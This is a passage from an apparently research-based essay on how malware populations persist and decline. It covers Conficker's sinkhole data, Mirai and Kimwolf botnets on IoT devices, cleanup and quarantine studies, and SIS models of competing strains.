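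The first variant, A, spread only through the flaw. An error limited its random scans to a quarter of all addresses, and Aben used this limit to check how the first victims were infected. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the addresses sending such probes lay in the reachable quarter, as chance would predict. Between 01:30 and 05:00 UTC on the first day, the share among new addresses jumped to over 70%, so random scanning must have caused most of the early infections. The share then slowly fell, probably because other routes of infection contributed more over time, although machines changing their addresses would have had a similar effect.

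Variant B, released on 29 December, added two of these routes. It copied itself to USB sticks, and it tried more than 240 common passwords on shared folders. Both routes could get the worm past a firewall and onto even a patched computer. By early February 2009, B was active at just under three million addresses and A at just under one million. Porras and colleagues think the new routes may largely explain B's success. USB sticks also undid cleanups, because people saved their files to a stick, removed the worm from the PC, and then reinfected the PC by plugging the stick back in.

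Conficker also disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security websites. Microsoft distributed its malware removal tool through Windows updates, so many infected PCs would have stopped receiving both the tool and the patch. They would have stayed cut off even if no one was still running the botnet.

### The daily list of domains

Each day, Conficker's bots tried 250 domain names produced by a domain generation algorithm, a routine that turns the date into a list of names. Every bot fed the same date into the same random-number generator, so they all got the same list. When a server at one of these names sent a program, the bot ran it only if the program's digital signature was valid.

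Defenders could calculate the lists of domain names in advance, but they had to block every name, while the operator needed only one. Conficker A and B produced different lists, totalling 500 names a day. The security company FireEye had tried the same defence against the spam botnet Srizbi in late 2008, but it could not afford to keep registering names, and Srizbi's operators regained control after about two weeks. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, shared the work of blocking Conficker's names. Their alliance became the Conficker Working Group.

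The group blocked nearly all the domain names, but twice in March 2009 it made small errors, which let the operators update nearly a million machines to variant C. From 1 April, this variant generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, many of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade all the registries to cooperate.

The longer list helped the operator less than its size suggests. Each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 domain names a day, so a single registered name would reach about 1% of the bots in that time. If the bots chose at random, the operator would have needed 69 names to reach half of them. But C's bots could also pass updates directly to one another, so reaching a few of them might have been enough. Some members of the working group suspected that the list was a decoy to keep defenders busy and that the direct connections were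 the real threat.

The signature check stopped rival criminals from taking over the botnet. Defenders who held the domains could count the bots, but the same check would have made the bots reject a removal program.

### The operators fall silent

In April 2009 the operators used a new variant, E, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, which sold for $50 to $100, on their C machines. E removed itself on 3 May. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* notes that E left the network of direct connections in place, but the operators did little or nothing with it. By April 2010 Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure was calling Conficker a "headless botnet" (Prince 2010, *Conficker*).

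Nobody has established why Conficker's makers stopped. The Rendon Group mentions the possibility that publicity scared the author off. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus business. But nobody ever claimed Microsoft's $250,000 reward for information leading to the conviction of its creators, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017).

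Variants A and B did not need an operator to spread. C apparently could not spread by itself, since The Rendon Group lists no means of infection for it and describes it as an update to machines that already had the worm. The number of addresses with C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, halving every five or six months. A and B meanwhile levelled off at about six million addresses. If owners were removing A and B as quickly as C, the two variants must have made nearly 200,000 new infections a week to replace the losses. But owners may have removed C faster, because it received more publicity and an unexpected offer of antivirus software could have alerted some of them.

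### What the sinkhole logs recorded

Asghari and colleagues used the working group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly 62 countries got rid of the worm. Conficker suits this purpose unusually well because its operators had gone. In most botnets, the operators keep infecting new machines and updating old ones, which hides the effect of cleanup. The patch and the sinkholes were also in place by early 2009, so later changes in Conficker infections mostly reflect what owners and internet providers did.

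The researchers fitted each country's infections with logistic growth up to a peak and exponential decay after it. With t in weeks:

bots(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r (t − T))) before week P

bots(t) = H e^(−d (t − P)) from week P on

L is the level at which growth would eventually stop, r is the growth rate and T is the week in which infections reach half of L. P is the week of the peak, and H is the peak's height, which equals the value of the growth curve in week P so that the two pieces join. The decay rate d is the fraction by which infections shrink each week. The curve accounted for at least 95% of the variation in every country.

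Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. No outside event explains the timing, because the patch was already two years old and the arrests came only in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Countries where infections grew faster also tended to peak earlier. Asghari and colleagues conclude that the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. In business networks, administrators may also have finally brought reinfection under control.

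The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, or 37% a year. In the slowest countries it was about 0.005, or 23% a year, and in the fastest the infected population shrank by more than half each year. These are net rates, so the curve would look the same whether owners removed 0.9% of infections a week and the worm made no new ones, or they removed 3% and the worm replaced 2.1%. The worm did replace some, since two North American providers told the researchers that customers had caught it again soon after cleaning their machines.

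### From a million machines to a thousand

At the median rate of 0.009 per week, the infected population halves every ln 2 / 0.009 = 77 weeks. Falling from one million machines to one thousand takes ln 1,000 / 0.009 = 768 weeks, or nearly 15 years. Almost a million machines were still infected in September 2014, so a thousand would be left around mid-2029. At the slowest countries' rate, the same fall would take more than 26 years. Even if a botnet halved every year, it would take ten years to shrink that much.

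There are few later figures to check this projection against. *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* (Lemos, 2016) cites working group data showing traffic from about 600,000 addresses in June 2016, compared with the projection of about 450,000 machines for that date. There seems to be no newer published count of the whole population. The earlier counts vary widely, mainly because they cover different lengths of time. For instance, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) recorded 24.9 million addresses in eight days, while SecurityWeek estimated that four million addresses a day in early 2011 meant about two million PCs.

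| Date | Count | Unit and time window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2009 | under 1 million (A), under 3 million (B) | active addresses | Porras and colleagues |
| Late 2009 | about 6 million (A and B) | addresses, window not given | The Rendon Group |
| January 2010 | 24.9 million | addresses in eight days | Shin and colleagues |
| Early 2011 | at least 4 million | addresses per day | SecurityWeek |
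| September 2014 | nearly 1 million | machines (estimate) | Asghari and colleagues |
| Late 2014 | 12 million | addresses in six weeks | Asghari and colleagues |
| June 2016 | about 600,000 | addresses, window not given | Lemos |

If the figures for 2014 and 2016 are comparable, which is doubtful, the worm was declining by only about a quarter a year. A slowdown would not be surprising, because infections fall faster in some countries than in others. If a million infected machines were split evenly between countries where infections fall by 50% a year and countries where they fall by 23%, about 151,000 would be left after five years, 90% of them in the slower countries. A constant decline of 37% a year would leave 99,000. Because the slower countries account for a growing share of the remaining infections, a projection based on the median country's rate of decline is probably too optimistic.

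About 4,000 machines would still be infected in July 2026 at the median rate of decline, and about 30,000 at the slower rate. These estimates exclude infected computers on networks not connected to the internet, because those computers never contact a sinkhole.

Antivirus companies publish much larger numbers, but they count something else. Trend Micro reported 2,564,618 infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop. That total covers a whole year, presumably comes from its own customers, and, as with WannaCry, one infected machine can trigger many detections. Such figures also differ widely between companies. Lemos reports that Conficker made up 20% of the attacks Check Point recognised in March 2016, while Microsoft ranked it only 39th among the threats it saw.

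### Why some countries had more infections

At the peak, the number of infected addresses in an average hour ranged across countries from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. Countries differed partly because people used different versions of Windows. Asghari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the height of a country's peak and its combined share of Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions, in January 2010.

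After dividing each peak by that share, the researchers compared the result with a United Nations index of countries' information technology and with estimates of how much software was unlicensed. Together these two factors explained 78% of the remaining variation, measured on a logarithmic scale. Countries with low technological development had 2.2 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with high development, and countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many as those with little. (High and low mean one standard deviation above and below the average.) Faster broadband tended to go with slower growth (a correlation of −0.30), probably because richer countries have both faster connections and better-maintained computers.

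Unlicensed software may have led to more infections because many people with pirated copies of Windows turned off automatic updates. They feared that an update would disable their copy, even though Microsoft said it supplied security updates to them too. A comparison of countries cannot prove this explanation, since countries with more piracy differ in many other ways.

These factors explain how high the worm's peak was but not how fast it declined. Asghari and colleagues conclude that such factors influenced both spread and cleanup, but their regression covers only the peak. Countries with high peaks did not tend to have slow declines. Belarus, for example, had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all.

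The researchers tested whether Conficker declined because people were replacing old computers. Its decline correlated only weakly, at 0.26, with the falling share of Windows XP and Vista. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than those versions of Windows did, so the owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade. This is a serious obstacle for any plan to eliminate a worm by waiting for people to replace old computers.

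### National anti-botnet centres

Several governments and industry groups created centres to speed up cleanup. These centres collect reports of infected addresses from sources such as sinkholes and pass them to internet providers, which can identify and warn the customers. Germany's centre, which opened in 2010, also offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Australia, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the Netherlands had similar programmes by late 2011, and Finland had run a notification system since 2005.

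Countries with these programmes did not get rid of Conficker noticeably faster. Asghari and colleagues compared decay rates in countries with and without them using a rank test, which ranks all the countries and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The result was p = 0.54, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about half the time even if the programmes had no effect. Some countries with programmes had low infection peaks, but so did similarly wealthy countries without them.

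The test could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only a handful of the 62 countries had a centre. Staff at Germany's centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before it opened. Data from the Netherlands suggest that providers can reduce infections. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own programmes by 2011, and retail providers' share of the country's infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. The ratio of infections at retail providers to infections elsewhere in the country therefore fell to less than a quarter of its 2010 level. No other country in the comparison had a similar drop, and in Korea the providers' share rose slightly.

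Participants in the German and Dutch programmes told the researchers that they had passed the Conficker reports on to providers, but the providers may not have acted on them. Contacting customers costs money, and a provider could reasonably have decided that other infections mattered more because the working group had already cut the botnet off from its operators.

Asghari and colleagues reply that a machine with Conficker is probably open to other malware too. In late 2014 they compared six weeks of Conficker addresses with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet used for bank fraud, after defenders had seized part of its control network. About 284,000 of the 1.9 million GameOver Zeus addresses, or 15%, also appeared in the Conficker logs. When they compared the lists day by day, the overlap was 6%. The daily figure is more reliable because two customers may have used the same address at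 different times over the six weeks. However, two computers behind one home router, each with a different infection, would still count as a match.

An overlap of 6% is far more than chance would produce, given how few subscribers had either infection. It shows that Conficker was often a sign of a poorly protected computer or household. It is a weaker argument for making Conficker a priority. The same 284,000 addresses were only 2.4% of the 12 million with Conficker, and a provider worried about GameOver Zeus could have used the GameOver Zeus list to contact those customers directly.

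Notification also had limits. The two North American providers warned customers about Conficker, but some ignored repeated messages. Licensing rules prevented the providers from handing out a removal tool themselves, so they had to send people to other websites. Jose Nazario, who led the working group's cleanup effort, said in Threatpost's *Conficker Working Group* that he considered the effort unsuccessful. Members had discussed mailing out millions of CDs that would combine a removal program with songs or game demos.

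### Persistence through neglect

Conficker persisted because the people who could have removed it did not know about it or had too little reason to act. Malware can persist this way without an operator or new code, but it must be harmless enough for the infected machines to keep working. The broken copies of WannaCry lasted for similar reasons.

Even people whose job was to look for infections lost interest. In February 2014 Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker because it produced only a handful of alerts a day and Jisc no longer thought such a minor threat was worth the effort (Jisc, 2014). It continued to pass on reports from Shadowserver and others. Joe Stewart, a member of the original working group, told Lemos that owners of old and often pirated PCs had no motivation to fix them, and that "we just have to wait for hard drive failure."

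In factories and power stations, that wait can last for decades. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes the discovery of Conficker at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that the worm is still spreading through industrial networks. Carhart and Hoff work for Dragos, an industrial security company, and know of these infections from clients who asked for help, so their evidence shows that the worm is still active but not how common it is. Carhart writes in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post about the same work, that companies installing network monitoring for the first time in years often find between 10 and 70 different worms.

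Carhart and Hoff argue that practical obstacles, not simply negligence, keep plant owners from removing the worm. Many of the computers are too old for current security software, and some suppliers' contracts forbid any changes to them. Installing a patch may require a shutdown that is possible only once or twice a year, and a careless cleanup can stop production or endanger people. Leaving the worm alone can therefore be sensible in the short term, particularly if it has caused no obvious trouble for years. Meanwhile, the plant's defences tend to weaken as antivirus subscriptions lapse and engineers add exceptions to the firewall until it blocks very little.

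Neglect also does harm, which tends to grow as the equipment ages. The worm's attempts to spread can overload old networks and crash fragile machines, and a known infection may cause legal problems. Some owners eventually try to remove it, but Carhart and Hoff describe clients who called for help only after a second or third attempt had failed. A contractor's laptop or USB stick can bring Conficker back into a plant that has just been cleaned, and the old computers there may still have the flaw that Microsoft patched in 2008. Replacing them can cost millions, so a control system installed in 2003 may still be running Windows XP.

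## Mirai and the devices that are never patched

Conficker survived on PCs whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had already published, but owners of cheap security cameras and TV boxes often have no patch to install. Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, infected hundreds of thousands of these devices. Kimwolf, a botnet that researchers trace back to Mirai, was running on about two million of them at the start of 2026.

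### Why these devices form a reservoir

A reservoir is a set of hosts that stay vulnerable for years, so malware can keep reinfecting them. Cameras, video recorders, routers and TV boxes form a reservoir partly because many makers gave a whole product line the same factory password and few of the devices updated themselves. Some countries have since outlawed shared factory passwords for new products. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) warn that a maker who ends support can leave hundreds of thousands of working devices without further fixes. Owners have little reason to replace a camera that still records.

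Owners rarely notice an infection, because the device keeps working and often has no screen to show a warning. Nobody else can easily tell them, because no public record links a camera to its owner. Usually only the internet provider can work out which customer to contact, and even the provider often can't tell which device in the home is infected.

Microsoft could write one patch for hundreds of millions of PCs, but the devices Mirai infected came from dozens of manufacturers in many countries, each with its own software.

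### Growth, peak and decline

An infected device tried random internet addresses. When another device answered, Mirai guessed its login from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords. If a guess worked, Mirai sent the address and login to the operator's server, and a separate program installed the malware. Mirai spread like a worm but, unlike the first versions of Conficker, needed its operator's servers to do so.

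Operators used Mirai mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. In September 2016, one attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, the largest publicly disclosed attack up to that time.

Antonakakis and colleagues followed the botnet until the end of February 2017 with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. They could recognise Mirai because one number in each of its probes, which is normally random, always matched the target's address. They would have expected about 86 such packets by chance, but recorded 116.2 billion. These came from 55.4 million addresses, but home devices often change address, so the researchers estimated the botnet's size from the number of hosts scanning at the start of each hour. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware from honeypots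 and a public archive, and matched infected addresses with scans that could reveal the type of device. Most of the devices they could identify were cameras, recorders and home routers, though nearly 70% of the responses contained nothing that could identify the device.

| Time | Infected devices (estimate) |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 1 minute | 834 |
| After 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
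| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Mirai probably reached 834 devices in its first minute because a single server had scanned the internet for two hours earlier that night. After that, it doubled about every 75 minutes, much more slowly than Code Red. The researchers suggest this was because the devices were slow, few password guesses worked, or the operator's installation server could not keep up. Most bots scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, about 6,000 times slower than a Slammer host.

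The November peak came from a variant that began on 26 November to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. Many of its victims were in Europe. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service, quickly updated their routers remotely, which probably explains why the peak was brief. A provider that manages its customers' routers can therefore remove them from the reservoir, but nobody had remote access of this kind to most of the cameras and recorders.

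The longer decline, from 300,000 devices to 100,000, was concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia lost 38,589 bots, 98.5% of its total, between September and February. Together with VNPT in Vietnam and the telecom company Claro, it accounted for about 30% of the losses. The companies themselves probably intervened, since thousands of owners acting separately were unlikely to clear 98.5% of a network. But researchers using the telescope could not tell a repaired device from one whose provider had blocked its scans, and they would have missed any variant whose author had changed the telltale number.

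### What publishing the source code changed

On 30 September 2016 someone posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. By the end of February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of control servers, with no infrastructure shared between groups, though they could not confirm that each had a different operator. From November on, they also found 48 new lists of usernames and passwords.

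Within weeks, in mid-October, two newer botnets overtook the original, judging by how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up each botnet's control domains. One of them attacked Dyn, a company that translates domain names into IP addresses, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach. The other attacked a Liberian phone company and later exploited the router flaw.

Publishing Mirai's source code does not seem to have increased the total number of infected devices at first. The new operators mostly competed for devices that the original Mirai could already infect, and the total did not peak until eight weeks later, when one of them found a way to infect other routers. New features did not guarantee success. The botnet with the most DNS lookups showed no changes to its code, while one that kept adding passwords ranked 19th of the 33.

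Nobody can know how Mirai would have developed if the code had stayed private, since its author was already improving it and at least 24 versions were in circulation before the release. Once the code was public, arresting the author could not end Mirai. By the time Krebs identified him in January 2017 and British police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker in February, others were already running their own copies.

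### Why rebooting does not end Mirai

Mirai deletes its own file after it starts and, on most devices, remains only in working memory. Restarting the device removes Mirai but leaves the factory password in place.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, infected seven vulnerable devices with a captured copy of Mirai and rebooted them, which cleared all seven. They then reconnected the devices to the internet, repeating the procedure three times. Six of the seven caught malware again within an hour on average. The router took less than two minutes and the slowest storage device took 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

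The SIS model describes this cycle. A device stays infected for 1/g on average and then stays clean for 1/(b i), since b i is the rate at which the infected share i of the pool attacks it. The share of time it spends infected is therefore

(1/g) / (1/g + 1/(b i))

In a steady state this equals i, and solving for i gives the familiar level 1 − g/b. The six devices stayed clean for 21 minutes on average. If an owner rebooted such a device a week after each infection, it would be infected 99.8% of the time. Rebooting after a day would reduce that only to 98.6%. To keep the device clean half the time, the owner would have to reboot it 21 minutes after each infection.

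Even a coordinated reboot would probably fail to eliminate Mirai. If the owners of 99% of 300,000 infected devices restarted them at the same moment, 3,000 would still be infected. That is more than the 834 devices from which the botnet grew to 64,500 in less than a day in August 2016.

### The quarantine experiment

Internet providers are the obvious candidates to do more than ask people to reboot, because more than 87% of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues saw belonged to home broadband networks. The researchers worked with a European provider that quarantined infected customers. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and any other page led to a notice about the infection. They could leave by filling in a form about what they had done about it, and the provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

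Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to be quarantined with advice, to get the same advice by email, or to get no notice for 14 days. They compared these customers with others whom the provider had quarantined earlier, using a more technical notice, and with customers of two other networks where the provider warned nobody.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
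|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, earlier notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Customers counted as clean only if their connection showed no sign of Mirai for another 21 days. This rule probably misclassified some customers who had removed the malware but caught it again.

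Quarantine worked, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The gap between 92% and 74% amounts to about seven customers in a group of 40. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 33 percentage points. Email made no detectable difference, perhaps because only six of the 16 recipients whom the researchers interviewed remembered reading it. (The server administrators in the Heartbleed study did respond to notifications, but looking after servers was their job.)

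Many customers acted without understanding the problem. About a third of those in quarantine mentioned running a virus scanner on their PC, which cannot clean a camera. But around 40% also unplugged a device, which works even if the owner misunderstands the infection.

Three quarters of the home customers who received no warning were also clean after two weeks. Much of this probably happened because people turned devices off or carried them elsewhere. In this group, 37% of infections disappeared within an hour. Business equipment tends to stay on, which fits its slower cleanup.

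The median infection lasted 66 hours, but 26% of devices were still infected after 14 days. If every device had had the same chance of losing Mirai each hour, only 3% would still have been infected by then. Some devices must therefore have been restarted much less often than others, or caught Mirai again soon after restarting.

### Why so few customers caught Mirai again

The laboratory tests suggest that most cleaned devices should have been reinfected within the hour. Yet of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only five showed signs of Mirai again during five months of later monitoring. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

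Some customers had unplugged the device for good, changed its password or reset their router, which on certain models closes the openings that let outsiders reach the device. These steps cannot fully explain why devices stayed clean, because most customers who had received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks. The researchers could not rule out that other malware had taken over the devices and scanned in a way the telescope did not recognise. However, Mirai's overall level in their telescope data stayed roughly constant, so the known variants were still active.

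The SIR model may therefore describe this provider's customers better than SIS, at least over a few months. The laboratory devices were deliberately left open to the internet with their factory passwords, but many home devices may be exposed only briefly, for instance while a router is misconfigured. The worldwide number of infected devices could still hold steady if newly exposed devices replaced the ones that dropped out and a core of permanently exposed devices kept being reinfected. No one has measured the size of that core.

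The sample also limits how far the results apply to other networks. All the randomised customers came from one provider, which relied on infection reports from Shadowserver. Those reports covered only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope detected in the same network, and the customers they identified may not have been typical.

Other providers have little incentive to copy the scheme. About half the quarantined customers called the help desk, and six of the 137 threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider bears these costs, while most of the benefit goes to the targets of DDoS attacks.

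### From Mirai to Aisuru and Kimwolf

The Chinese security company XLab first described Aisuru in late 2024, and researchers usually class it as a descendant of Mirai. Aisuru became known for record DDoS attacks in 2025. That October, Krebs on Security, the site that Mirai had attacked in 2016, reported that Aisuru's operators were turning to the quieter and more lucrative business of renting out infected devices as residential proxies. These relay paying customers' traffic through people's home connections, as BADBOX 2.0 does.

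Kimwolf has been active since at least August 2025. The Hacker News describes it as an Android variant of Aisuru, but Krebs on Security (2026) concludes from XLab's analysis that a different group appears to run Aisuru. Both can be true because related code can pass from one group to another. The site also acknowledges that it probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity.

Most of Kimwolf's victims are cheap Android TV boxes for streaming films and sport. Many come with a hidden program that turns them into residential proxies. The security company Synthient bought several of the most commonly infected models and found such a program already running. Its founder, Benjamin Brundage, found that nearly all the boxes he tested also had a factory maintenance feature switched on, which gave anyone on the same network full control without a password.

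Kimwolf's operators reached the boxes through the proxy services. They sent requests through a proxy in someone's home, as a paying customer would, but aimed them at the proxy device itself or at other devices in the same home. The services were supposed to block such requests, but the operators had found a way around the check. According to Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, the operators found and infected a vulnerable device within minutes after it joined the proxy pool.

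This differs from a worm in a way that matters for persistence. In the SIS model new infections come from existing ones, so a population that reaches zero stays there. Kimwolf's operators instead infected devices from their own servers, through a pool of proxies that other companies maintained. If c is the rate at which they reach and infect each vulnerable device, the infected share follows

di/dt = c (1 − i) − g i

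and settles at c / (c + g). That level is above zero whenever c is, even if the botnet starts again with no devices at all. Brundage told Krebs on Security that he had seen Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after someone disrupted its control servers.

### How large Kimwolf became

XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected at least 1.8 million devices, and Synthient estimated more than two million at the start of 2026. XLab had recorded 2.7 million IP addresses but warned that this was not a count of devices. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week, roughly six for each device it estimated. The agreement between the two companies is reassuring but not conclusive, because the TV boxes are in different time zones and people switch them off at night, which makes the true number harder to determine.

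Less detail is available about Aisuru's size. Krebs on Security reports that when authorities seized the servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets in March 2026, the US government estimated that the four together had more than three million devices. If Kimwolf had about two million, the other three had roughly a million between them.

The internet company Cloudflare measured one attack at 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 48 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Synthient attributes it to Kimwolf. If two million devices had shared the traffic equally, each would have sent about 15 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle. The number of devices that took part is unknown.

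### Devices behind a router

Home routers drop unrequested connections, which had hidden many devices from scanning worms. In 2017, resetting a router could put a camera beyond Mirai's reach even though the camera was still vulnerable. Kimwolf got past this protection by using a proxy that was already inside the home. The router treated the proxy's traffic as a connection the household had started, and the attack on the next device stayed within the home network.

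The device running the proxy does not have to belong to the household. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest whose phone has a game with a hidden proxy program. While the phone is on the home's Wi-Fi, attackers can use it to infect a TV box and a digital photo frame, and both remain infected after the guest leaves. Similarly, an outsider who finds a proxy on a company's office network could use it to attack other machines there.

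Routers still block ordinary scans, so they protect homes with no proxy inside. But a device behind a router is safe only if every other device on the network can be trusted. Counts based on internet scans also miss the vulnerable devices that Kimwolf could reach. Synthient found about six million addresses with vulnerable devices in the pool of IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service, though the number of devices was probably much lower.

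IPIDEA patched the vulnerability on 28 December 2025, eleven days after Synthient warned it and ten other services. Synthient says that IPIDEA was not involved with Kimwolf's operators. This one company's patch cut off the main route to millions of devices, much as npm's operator could stop downloads of Shai-Hulud. The boxes remained just as vulnerable, and anyone who found another way into those home networks could infect them.

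### How a lineage outlives its infections

A malware lineage persists as long as someone runs a botnet built from its code. Half the Mirai infections in the group that received no notice in Çetin's study were gone within three days, but botnets built from Mirai's code have appeared and disappeared for about ten years.

Mirai's descendants need people to maintain servers, adapt the code and find new ways into devices. Conficker is almost the reverse, since the same few programs have kept infecting old PCs with no one in charge. If all of Mirai's operators stopped, most infections would probably disappear within weeks as owners switched their devices off, and no new ones would replace them. So far new operators have kept appearing because the code is free, the devices are still vulnerable and they can make money from using them.

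Proxies may make that business more durable, because a proxy can earn money for years without the device's owner noticing, while a DDoS attack attracts attention and can slow the owner's connection. In June 2026 Krebs on Security reported on Popa, another Android botnet, which had relayed traffic through millions of TV boxes for four years.

Individual infections may also last longer now than they did in 2016. Çetin and colleagues expected cleanup rates to fall as malware for such devices became able to survive a reboot, and they cite a first example from 2018. A TV box that leaves the factory with a proxy program installed has no clean state to restore, so Synthient advises owners of boxes infected with Kimwolf to wipe or destroy them.

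## Competition between malware families for the same machines

After Mirai's source code became public in 2016, dozens of operators tried to infect the same cameras and routers. Malware families compete when infection by one makes a machine harder for another to infect or keep. If two families cannot run side by side, the one that reaches a machine first has the advantage. A family can also delete a rival's program, or close the flaw it came through so that no other family can use it.

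Families that use the same machines do not always compete. In the months after July 2001, monitors at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory confirmed attacks from 139,000 hosts with Code Red, 125,000 with CodeRedII and 63,000 with Nimda, a worm released on 18 September 2001. About 20,000 hosts had two of these worms and 1,000 had all three, together roughly 7% of the total, though not necessarily at the same time. One family can also help another. CodeRedII left a backdoor (a hidden way in) on each machine it infected, and Nimda searched for these backdoors as one of its five ways of spreading.

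### Two strains that exclude each other

A second equation is enough to extend the SIS model to two strains, A and B, that cannot share a host. Let x be the share of the pool infected with A, y the share infected with B, and u = 1 − x − y the share that is uninfected. A has the rates b and g, and B has b′ and g′:

dx/dt = b x u − g x

dy/dt = b′ y u − g′ y

Strain A grows only while the uninfected share of hosts, u, is above g/b, and strain B only while u is above g′/b′. The strain with the lower threshold keeps growing after the other has started to shrink, and it infects hosts until too few uninfected ones are left to sustain its rival, which dies out. A strain's reproduction number, R0, is the inverse of its threshold (b/g for A), so the strain with the higher R0 wins. *Extinction time for the weaker of two competing SIS epidemics* (2018) analyses a version of this model that includes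 random chance, and the strain with the higher R0 wins there too.

Suppose A has b = 0.5 and g = 0.1 per day, as in the earlier SIS example, and B has b = 0.3 and g = 0.03. To avoid shrinking, A needs at least 20% of the pool to be uninfected, and B needs only 10%. A spreads faster in an uninfected pool and, without B, would settle at 80%. At that level, B can still grow by 3% a day. If B then holds a thousandth of the pool, it catches up with A after about seven months. A eventually disappears and B settles at 90%. B wins although it spreads more slowly, because its infections last 33 days on average and A's last only ten.

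The total infected share has risen from 80% to 90%. In this model, the strain that leaves the fewest hosts uninfected always wins, so competition cannot reduce long-run infections below the level the stronger strain would reach alone.

*Modeling the Spread of Multiple Contagions on Multilayer Networks* (2017) includes a short proof that two such strains cannot both last. If they did, u would have to stay at 20% for A and at 10% for B at the same time. (Strains with exactly the same ratio of g to b are an exception.)

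The result is less certain when the strains spread through different networks of contacts. In *May the Best Meme Win!*, Sahneh and Scoglio (2013) proved that both can survive, mainly when the best-connected machines on one strain's network are not the best-connected on the other's. *Discrete-Time Two-Strain Epidemic Dynamics on Complex Networks* (2025) also includes coexistence as a possible outcome. *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes* (2021) shows that on some networks either strain can win, depending on how many hosts each has at the start.

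### How eviction changes the winner

Now suppose that A can also take hosts from B, but B cannot take any from A. Let f be A's success rate against hosts that have B, relative to its success rate against uninfected hosts. A's equation gains the term f b x y, and B's equation loses the same amount. With the rates above, the outcome depends on f:

| f | Winner | Infected share at the end |
|---|---|---|
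| below 7.5% | B | 90% |
| 7.5% to 11% | whichever strain is well established first | 80% or 90% |
| above 11% | A | 80% |

Strain A, whose infections are short, would lose to strain B, whose infections are long, if it could not evict B. But A wins if its attacks succeed about one ninth as often on machines infected with B as on uninfected ones. Fewer machines are then infected than if B had won, so competition can reduce the total when the strain with short infections evicts the other.

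A strain that closes the flaw it used to enter a machine prevents rivals from using that flaw to evict it. If the flaw reopens when the infection ends, the machine can be infected through it again; otherwise, every strain that relies on the flaw has one fewer machine to infect.

### When operators do the infecting

Kimwolf's operators infected devices from their own servers, so new infections did not depend on how many devices they already held. If two operators reach vulnerable devices at rates c and c′, the equations become

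dx/dt = c u − g x

dy/dt = c′ u − g′ y

Neither operator can drive the other out. The two botnets settle at x = (c/g) u and y = (c′/g′) u, and the uninfected share is

u = 1 / (1 + c/g + c′/g′)

If c = g and c′ = g′, each operator ends up with a third of the pool, whereas either alone would have half. The second operator takes devices from the first but raises their combined share from 50% to 67%. If the first operator then stops, the second gains half of the freed devices, and the total share falls back to 50%.

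### Code Red, CodeRedII and Blaster

Code Red declined sharply when CodeRedII appeared on 4 August 2001 and began exploiting the same flaw. Roessler (2001), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, fitted curves to the counts from one site. Before 4 August, Code Red had been declining slowly, most likely because owners were patching their machines. For about 18 hours that day, its decline followed an inverted logistic curve, as it would if Code Red was losing each machine that CodeRedII gained.

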